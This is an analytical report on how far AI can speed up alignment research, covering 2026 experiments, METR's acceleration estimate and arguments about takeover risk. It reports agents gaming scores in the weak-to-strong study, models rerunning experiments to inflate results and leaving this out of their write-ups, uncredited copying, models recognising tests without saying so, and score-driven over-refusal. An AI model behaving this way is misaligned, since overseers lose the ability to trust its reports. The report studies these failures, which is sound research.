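| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

These are shares of a total that tripled, so people did more reviewing than before. By these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI made developers faster but did not noticeably increase how much careful review each person did.

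After human attention declined, developers reverted (undid) merged changes no more often than before, and they made no more follow-up fixes. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have been good enough to replace it. Problems could also take longer to appear, or never lead to a revert. He and colleagues call their quality measures coarse and warn that the merge rate provides little information once review has become more lenient. They did not measure the value of the added code.

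A stable revert rate is fairly reassuring for a product team, because bad code often breaks something that users notice. It is much less reassuring for integration in alignment research, because a test for deception can miss a new kind of deceptive model and still run without errors, so nobody has an obvious reason to revert it.

### Progress at about twice the earlier pace

Agent hours and lines of code are inputs to research, whose output is better models. METR's assessment is the most thorough outside attempt to measure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. METR studied internal data, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the doubling applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to March 2024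 through October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning models get nearly everything right, so further progress is hard to see.

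METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but is very uncertain about this estimate. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. If so, Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people still did or directed the most important work.

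Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public and private statements also differ in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR used figures in that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one indicator. The public wording was defensible because the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but most readers would have imagined a factor further below two.

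Measures of progress also lag. METR (2026) explains in a July note on research automation that an improvement in capabilities is visible only once a model has it. Work that agents did in October may first appear in the scores of a model released the following spring. Activity counts are more up to date, but they overstate progress because failed runs count as much as successful ones, extra code may be of little value, and faster execution leaves more work waiting for computing power or a decision. In Anthropic's figures, the amount of code grew eightfold and employees estimated that their output grew fourfold, but progress was about twice as fast.

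### Rough values for h and k

The evidence on k is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic describes an incident in which an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days, which makes Claude 8 to 12 times faster if a day is eight working hours. An employee also describes models that implement, test and evaluate people's ideas about ten times faster than before. Companies tend to publish their successes, so k = 10 may be too high for ordinary work. It also leaves out the time large experiments take to run on the chips.

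Anthropic discusses a scenario in which people set directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude does the rest. That would put h below 0.1, but the percentage is an assumption and leaves out the time people spend on review, integration and approval.

Another way to estimate h is to work backwards from METR's result. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration when the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Redwood Research's rough conversion gives the speed of labour that would produce this pace. If that speed is the overall speed-up S, and k is 10, the speed formula gives h and the speed lost to the human step.

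| Pace of progress, relative to before | Implied speed of labour | Human share h | Price of the human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.52 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 0.01 | 1.1 |

The middle row looks plausible. It matches the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll, and its slowdown is below the limit of 3.6 estimated from the idle time. If the human part were automated equally well, AI progress would be only about 1.5 times faster than it is now, because limited computing power would still hold it back.

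But METR considers all three rows possible, and between them h ranges from 1 percent to about half of the original cycle. The calculation also attributes every remaining delay to people, including delays from broken infrastructure and from tasks at which agents fail. So the data are consistent with a human step that slows research by a factor of two or three today, or one that hardly slows it at all. They give little support to the idea that companies already face the tenfold slowdown that the formula predicts at k = 100, because there is no sign that k is near 100 across a whole research cycle.

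### How little of this is about alignment research

None of these headline figures covers only alignment research. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The Anthropic employment study covers the whole company, including sales staff, and He and colleagues studied ordinary business software. METR's index measures how capable models are, and a model can become more capable without becoming safer.

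Alignment research includes plenty of coding and experiments, and the general figures are probably a fair guide for these. Work on the overall design is likely to have a larger human share, because more of it consists of judging evidence that has no clear measure of success. If h were 0.3 for that work, with k still at 10, it would run only 2.7 times faster than before, and keeping the human step would make it 3.7 times slower than full automation. These values are illustrative. Replacing them would require logs from actual alignment teams showing how long a finished result waits for integration, how much of that time somebody spends thinking about it, and how often the thinking changes the decision.

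Even the division of resources between capabilities and safety research is unclear. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

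## Experiments in which AI chose the research direction

The estimate of how much people slow research assumes that AI would do their part equally well. If AI chooses directions worse than people do, fully automated cycles are still faster, but more of them lead nowhere. In the 100-day example at k = 10, removing people makes each cycle 1.9 times faster, so automation produces more good research only if AI-directed cycles succeed more than 53 percent as often as human-directed ones. At k = 100, each cycle becomes 10.9 times faster, and the break-even point drops to about 9 percent. Very fast AI could therefore choose poorly most of the time and still produce more good research than people would, as long as identifying the successful cycles takes little time and effort.

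In several experiments from 2026, AI agents decided what to try. They generally did best when people had already given them a good score to maximise, and much worse when they had to judge the quality of their own research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train models more capable than themselves, using feedback that is often wrong. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The aim is for the stronger model to become much better than the weak one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task for the weak and strong models was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better.

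The study measures success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher got 60 percent of answers right and the best possible score were 80 percent, a student that got 70 percent right would have recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 23 percent of the gap. The nine agents recovered 97 percent in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents came up with their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings in a forum.

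The two efforts had different conditions, though. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring let the agents tune their methods to the test data. Some agents also cheated. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which bypassed the teacher. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score changed. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but they had not predicted any of these tricks.

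The agents' best method also worked on data they had not tuned it for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that this method recovered 94 percent of the gap on maths and 47 percent on coding. The second-best method recovered 75 percent on maths but made coding performance worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical write-up identifies it as one that had recovered 78 percent of the gap, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that recovered 97 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because of how they applied the method, since they tried only one simple way of getting judgements from the model. They also warn that the agents'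 ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

People chose the problem and built the score, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. People also gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. These hints mattered a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered somewhat less than 69 percent, though this was still almost three times as much as the people had recovered. Writing nine vague hints takes very little time, so setting direction this way adds almost nothing to h.

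In development runs, agents did worse under closer control. Having to follow a fixed workflow hurt their results, and they did much worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance, because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

### Agents against ten alignment failures

The second study covers more ground. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure. These include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests in a disguise that gets past a model's training). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce one failure at a time in small open models.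 Their research loop worked like this:

1. Four agents survey the literature and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five research agents read the guide and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, and each chooses a method to try.
3. Each agent describes its method in a short paper before it has any results. A monitoring model checks that the code matches the paper and breaks no rules.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
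5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and tests whether its general abilities have collapsed.
6. The agent posts the result for the others to see and starts again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark, then combines these shares using a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares, a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

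For each of the ten failures, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. The top method from the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the failure in another. The methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every audit, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave and didn't just learn to pass particular tests.

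However, a higher leaderboard score did not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for two failures and rated them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, a method near the bottom got 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, the ratings were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the gain in safety therefore came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Because they audited so few methods, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the gains level off. If they do, some of the agents' research did not make models safer.

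All ten winning methods also lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. The check on general abilities missed these drops because each was within the margin of error.

In a later test, the agent and its subject were much closer in ability. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65 percent on an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. The agent's result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the agent was trying to raise the score on that same audit, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only these ten failures, not alignment overall.

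### Whether human ideas helped

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 training methods for seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented the methods and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

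The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which benefited from luck. The comparison is more useful for looking at cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher costs $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours therefore cost $960, plus the chips, while one idea that takes a researcher eight hours costs $1,200.

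A second experiment tested the choice of direction more directly. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that each started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In the guided runs, agents had to implement the human idea faithfully and then improve it, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both kinds of run did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

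That conclusion is sound for this setting, but the agents already had a lot of human guidance. Every run began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, and the agents relied heavily on it. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, which builds on a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the survey in a single trial run, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. So the experiment tested whether one more human idea helps agents that already have access to many ideas from the field.

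The agents would also have found some of the human ideas on their own. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it would give otherwise. They differ mainly in their refinements, which the agents could test but the person could not.

It is less clear why different starting points helped so much in April and not in August. In a test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each agent in some five-agent teams a different human idea. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 attempts, and they finished no better than teams with one shared idea or none. The literature survey may have already supplied the variety that the vague hints supplied in April, or jailbreaks may have a well-known kind of solution that any team soon finds. The studies also used different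 models, and neither was set up to separate these explanations.

### What happened when the score was poor

People also chose the benchmarks, and this choice mattered far more than the starting idea. Chen and colleagues ran one team on a single prompt injection benchmark instead of the usual set. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not seen, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on the first and made the model worse on the second (−11.9 percent).

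They repeated the test with three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other benchmarks was close to zero. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, many of which raised the score by making the model refuse more requests of any kind. In the worst case, a model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests. The set-up included a separate check for excessive refusal, which filtered these methods out.

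Here the agents only produced more research, although they had the same abilities and freedom as in the main experiment. The difference was that the score no longer measured what the researchers wanted. Chen and colleagues add that it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to methods that generalise, and they recommend using as many as possible. So of all the human decisions, the agents depended most on the choice of what to measure, which people had already made for every team.

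### Better than people when people are wrong

Research also involves many smaller choices about what to do next. Anthropic tested models on these choices using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

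The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026, in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But the selection of moments favours the models, because people had chosen badly at all 129. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

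Neither figure shows who chooses better on average, because that depends on how often researchers go astray. Suppose a share q of all moments resembles the first set and the rest resemble the second. The model's suggestion would then win

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time, which is more than half only if q is above about 68 percent. If experienced researchers went wrong that often, they would get very little done. The calculation is crude, since most moments are probably neither clear mistakes nor strong moves, and the 20 percent is Anthropic's figure for its models in general. Still, it gives no reason to hand every choice to the model.

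The test makes a better case for using the model as a second opinion. A researcher who consulted it at every step and could recognise the better suggestion would avoid many detours and keep their own good choices. It is unclear whether researchers could do this, because the judge in the test knew how the session ended. Consulting the model would also improve the human step without removing it.

### Inventing a method that already exists

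Having a score, even a reasonable one, does not guarantee success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

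On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the effect of doing this. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Because of such behaviour, a person has to check all of the AI-directed research, which makes it less useful even when some of it is good. In the break-even calculation, that checking puts a human step back into the cycle.

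Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by copying part of the method without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and making a known idea work.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that agents beat 28 researchers, because the agents were compared with very different human work. In Anthropic's studies, people tuned existing methods for a week or submitted ideas they had never tested. Epoch's comparison used a finished method that had worked well enough to publish, which is usually what remains after many failed attempts. It used only one such method, so the exact percentages should not be relied on heavily.

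### Research without a score

Agents had more trouble in a test with no score to maximise. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional chip time to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

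The agents did all the engineering without trouble, and both human authors found the opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The agents' problems began with the first disappointing results. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. In the persona study, the agent stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours.

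The agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback. Over about fifteen rounds, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A human researcher with bad reviews and days to spare would probably have gone back to an earlier idea.

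This suggests that setting a research direction is more a matter of repeatedly deciding whether to continue than of choosing where to start. Chen and colleagues' agents could make that decision easily because they got a new score after each attempt. The agents in the two paper projects had no score, so they had to interpret disappointing results themselves, and they mostly concluded that the idea was wrong when the experiment had been too weak to test it.

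The evidence is thin, since Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may also have held back Fable 5 in Epoch's test, so its failure there may understate what the underlying model can do.

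In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent chose even the research question. People gave it general instructions and one or two sentences that set the research area, and it wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality as low. Nobody compared these ratings with human reviews, so they are only a rough guide. Changing the one or two sentences changed the kind of research the agent produced, so a very small human contribution had a large effect, as the hints did in the April study.

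### How much research needs good judgement

Anthropic responds to results like these by arguing that agents may not need much "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work, if they can try very many ideas cheaply. Agents in the April study succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic also argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart.

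The argument is strong for problems with a reliable test, because the test can identify the one good idea among many poor ones. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of AI development consists of such problems, and that open-ended research may not be what limits the speed of that development.

The single-benchmark result is a problem for this argument in alignment research, because testing a hundred ideas against a misleading score selects the idea that best exploits the score. Wen and colleagues accept a version of this point, and expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without exploiting them.

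### What the experiments leave out

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought offers a way to see which kinds of alignment research these experiments cover. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field as follows:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, given an idea of what to aim for.
- Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
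- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

The April study is empirical research. The August study combines empirical research with direct alignment work, most clearly when Claude Sonnet 5 trained the early version of Opus 4.8. Agents were not asked to do conceptual research in either study.

Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although researchers now do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. He separates the two because AI could well take over the experiments first. Agents that can do capabilities research will probably also be able to run alignment experiments, since the skills overlap heavily. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a clear signal of progress. If experiments are automated first, good measures will become more valuable, because agents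 will optimize for whatever measures they are given.

Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too rare in earlier models for anyone to build one. They propose training a model to predict such failures from the failures of earlier generations. Some questions cannot be measured at all. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a forum post in favour of more safety benchmarks, gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Anyone who approves an overall design for the next model has to judge whether it will.

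Anthropic hopes that progress on measurable problems will eventually help with the others. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that work across many areas, developers could use them to train agents on tasks that people judge unreliably, such as planning a research project. This is partly why the company chose the weak-to-strong problem for its April study. The plan requires methods that carry over to new areas and larger models, which is where the April results were weakest.

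Integration is not among Cotton-Barratt's three types, and none of the experiments tested it. The August study came closest because Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve on all ten failures together. Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. But the agent could use a combined score to check whether the parts worked together. In the three-method defence against deception, the danger was that the detector and the adversarial test shared the same deceptive models, and neither part's score would show this.

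Researchers could test integration by planting a flaw of this kind in a set of finished results, each of which meets its brief. They could then give the same set to people and agents and count how often each group notices that two of the results rely on the same data. Until someone runs such a test, we have no basis for saying whether AI would do this part of the work even 53 percent as well as people.

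## Why slow alignment research is a risk when capabilities speed up

Alignment research has to be ready before the models it is meant to make safe. If AI brings those models forward by years and speeds up alignment research by less, the models arrive before the research is ready. A company could still leave people to integrate research results while nobody knows whether AI can do it as well, but the delay adds to this risk.

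Carlsmith describes this danger with two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI speeds up the research that produces still more capable AI. In the safety loop, people safely use AI to get better at handling the next, more capable AI. Carlsmith is most scared of scenarios in which the capabilities loop accelerates rapidly while the work in the safety loop still has to be done by people, who are slow and few.

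### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four premises:

- AI labour makes capability research much faster.
- The speed and number of people still limit alignment research.
- Making superintelligence safe takes a lot of work, and much of it has to be finished before superintelligence exists.
- Developers do not hold capabilities back for long.

The second premise is about people who do alignment research more or less by themselves, but people who keep authority over the design need to do only some of the steps. The argument is therefore a strong reason to use AI in alignment research, but whether a company also has to hand over the overall design depends on how long the remaining human steps take.

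A commenter on Carlsmith's essay wrote that its argument seems to depend on a company turning large amounts of computing power into alignment research very fast, which it can't do if people remain a required part of the process. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume AIs good enough at research for a complete hand-off without changing much of the analysis.

The third premise is the hardest to check, because nobody knows how much work is needed. Carlsmith accepts that the problem could turn out to be easy, or that superintelligence could be far enough away for people to solve it at their own speed, but considers it unwise to count on either. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, adds that alignment and capabilities research have no common scale for comparing their speed. The important question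 is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before models reach it.

### An illustration of the lag

Suppose that, at the pace before AI helped, alignment researchers need four years to prepare for a certain level of capability, and capability research will take four years to reach it. They would finish just in time. Then AI makes capability research 8 times faster and alignment research 3 times faster. The level is now six months away, and in six months researchers complete only 1.5 years' worth of alignment work, which leaves 2.5 years' worth undone. These numbers are made up, like those in the 100-day cycle.

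In general, let N be the years of alignment work needed and D the years until the level arrives, both at the old pace. If alignment research becomes a times faster and capabilities c times faster, the work done in time is aD/c. It is enough if

a/c ≥ N/D

There are two remedies, and a company can combine them:

| | Capabilities | Alignment | Level arrives after | Alignment work done (4 years needed) |
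|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8× | 3× | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| Faster alignment | 8× | 8× | 6 months | 4 years |
| Slower capabilities | 3× | 3× | 16 months | 4 years |
| Some of both | 5× | 5× | 9.6 months | 4 years |

The result is very sensitive to N. If 1.5 years of work were enough, the starting case would need no remedy. If ten years were needed, alignment research would have to become 20 times faster.

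The speed formula shows when people can keep control of the design and still meet the deadline, which requires four years' worth of alignment research in six months. Since the speed-up can never exceed 1/h, this eightfold speed-up requires a human share (h) below 12.5 percent, however fast the AI is. With h at 0.1 and k at 100, research runs 9.2 times faster, and 4.6 years' worth gets done in six months. Removing people would raise this to 50 years' worth, but the deadline doesn't require it. With h at 0.3, the same AI would deliver only 1.6 years' worth and miss the deadline. The harm from a human step therefore depends on whether research still meets the deadline, rather than on how many times slower the step makes it.

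Full automation could also miss the deadline if AI does the human part worse. The formula gives the starting case's threefold speed-up when k is 10 and people do 26 percent of the original cycle. Without people, alignment research would run 10 times faster and deliver five years' worth of work in six months. That would be enough if at least 80 percent of it were as useful as the human-directed work. Between 30 and 80 percent, full automation would produce more useful research than keeping people involved, but still too little. This calculation counts only useful work, so it omits the harm from a wrong result that everyone trusts, which may be worse than having no result.

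An eightfold pace is well above METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026. By Redwood Research's rough conversion, it would require labour to be about 85 times faster, which is far outside the range for which Redwood trusts its formula. At twice the old pace, the capability level in the example would be two years away, and a threefold speed-up of alignment research would deliver six years' work in that time. The measured acceleration alone therefore does not show that people are too slow. The worry is that the pace will rise faster than companies can reorganise their safety work.

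### If the pace keeps rising

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a simple model of how that could happen. If C is the ability of AI to do AI research, and improvements come in proportion to that ability, then

dC/dt = rC

where r is a constant, and C grows exponentially. Lermen infers that the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman systems could be very short, which would leave little time to study one generation and apply the lessons to the next.

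The equation alone doesn't establish this. Lermen points out that computing power and the efficiency of training methods already grow exponentially, but a quantity that grows exponentially with a fixed r always takes the same time to double. The doubling time shrinks only if r rises. The model also assumes that slow experiments, limited data and chips, and diminishing returns to ideas won't slow growth, and Lermen acknowledges that others expect they will.

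If the pace does rise, however, an average speed-up can be misleading. Suppose that, of four years' worth of capability progress at the old pace, the first year's worth takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Capabilities then reach the same level after about eleven months, which is later than in the starting case, but the last year's worth of progress takes about three weeks. Any alignment work that researchers can do only on models from that last stage has to fit into those weeks. If that work would have taken a year at the old pace, it has to go 16 times faster.

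### How much research a short lead could buy

A developer that is ahead of the others could pause and use its AI for alignment research. An analysis on an online forum for alignment researchers, based on computing figures from early 2023, estimates what this would achieve. In its scenario, a cautious coalition that is a few months ahead advances as fast as its competitors until the next step would carry a significant risk of AI taking over. The coalition then stops and puts all its effort into alignment until the others catch up.

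The estimate starts from a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips of the time. On those chips, copies of the model could write about 20 million tokens a second. The analysis assumes that 100 tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work, and that ten parallel streams can each write ten of those tokens. At about 50 tokens a second per stream, an AI researcher then works 5 times as fast as a person. Over a month, it does 15 times as much work, because it works 24 hours a day and a person works eight.

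On this basis, each month of lead is equivalent to 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. The inputs seem to give about 40,000 researchers, but the figure of 100 tokens is admittedly made up, so a factor of three hardly matters. A much larger model, trained over four months with a thousand times the computing power, would allow a hundred times as many copies.

With a three-month lead, the AI researchers would have the equivalent of 45 months, close to the four years in the illustration. Having thousands of them doesn't shorten a chain of steps that depend on one another. The lead is worth 45 months only if no step waits for a person. If people still did a tenth of the original cycle, the speed formula would give a speedup of 6.25 times instead of 15, and the lead would be worth about 19 months.

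According to the analysis itself, if the alignment methods rely on human supervision, the supervisors' speed or number could sharply limit progress. The analysis also gives reasons why the coalition might not get its three months. A thief who copied the model would end the lead at once. The coalition might also have to sell access to its models to pay for training, and selling access tends to reveal how models work.

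One of its recommendations is that researchers prepare well-scoped problems before the AI is ready to work on them. This makes keeping people in charge of alignment designs look more practical, because they would set much of the direction in advance and the coalition would not have to wait for it during the months of its lead. People would still have to integrate and approve the results in that time.

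### The hope that AI will solve alignment on the way

By November 2026, Paul Christiano thought such a period could be very close. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he put the chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if developers did not slow down at about one in three.

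In Patel's summary of the alignment plan that Christiano discusses, better automatic graders and fixes for reward hacking (a model getting a high score without doing what its developers wanted) should help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. People would have the least time to check the solution during that period.

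Even if each approach has low odds on its own, the odds that at least one works may be higher. If two approaches each had a 40 percent chance of working and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 64 percent. But the approaches could also fail together, like the detector and the adversarial test in the three-method example, and under this plan people would presumably also need AI to help judge how likely that is.

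Despite this hope, Christiano wants developers to pause progress on algorithms until they are better prepared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's position as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano's main practical concern is security, because if another country stole a model in the middle of the intelligence explosion, the model's developer could no longer slow down, even after seeing the model go wrong. In the illustration, slower capabilities help only if the developer that slows down also determines when the dangerous level arrives.

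Christiano accepts most of the premises behind the two-loop argument and still prefers the second remedy. His forecast makes a human-paced process look more dangerous if capabilities keep accelerating, but it is not evidence that AI would do the alignment work well.

### Capabilities may be easier to automate

Full automation closes the gap only if it speeds up alignment research as much as capability research. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, doubted this in a discussion of Carlsmith's essay. Dai wrote that companies can ultimately judge capability research by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. Capability research may therefore be easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort on automated alignment would remove the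 difference.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* attributes the difference to a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. A developer who wants AI to make money can reward it for its profits in a simulated market, then in a real one, and then for raising the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but a reckless company could survive a few failures even of the final test. The direct test of a superintelligence's alignment is to deploy it and see whether there is a catastrophe. Safe substitutes, such as asking human judges whether research looks good, may not measure the right thing.

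Lermen compares measures of capability and alignment. The best model solved about 20 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several solved more than 85 percent by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to score, especially in a model that recognises tests. In 29 percent of transcripts, Anthropic found signs in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that it recognised a test, but its output mentioned this in only about 1 percent.

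Lermen's claim that models cannot fake high performance is somewhat too strong, since both models in Epoch AI's experiment inflated their results. A company that believed an inflated result would probably discover the error when it used the method, and would lose some time and money. But a company that relies on a flawed safety argument may not get a second try, as Carlsmith notes.

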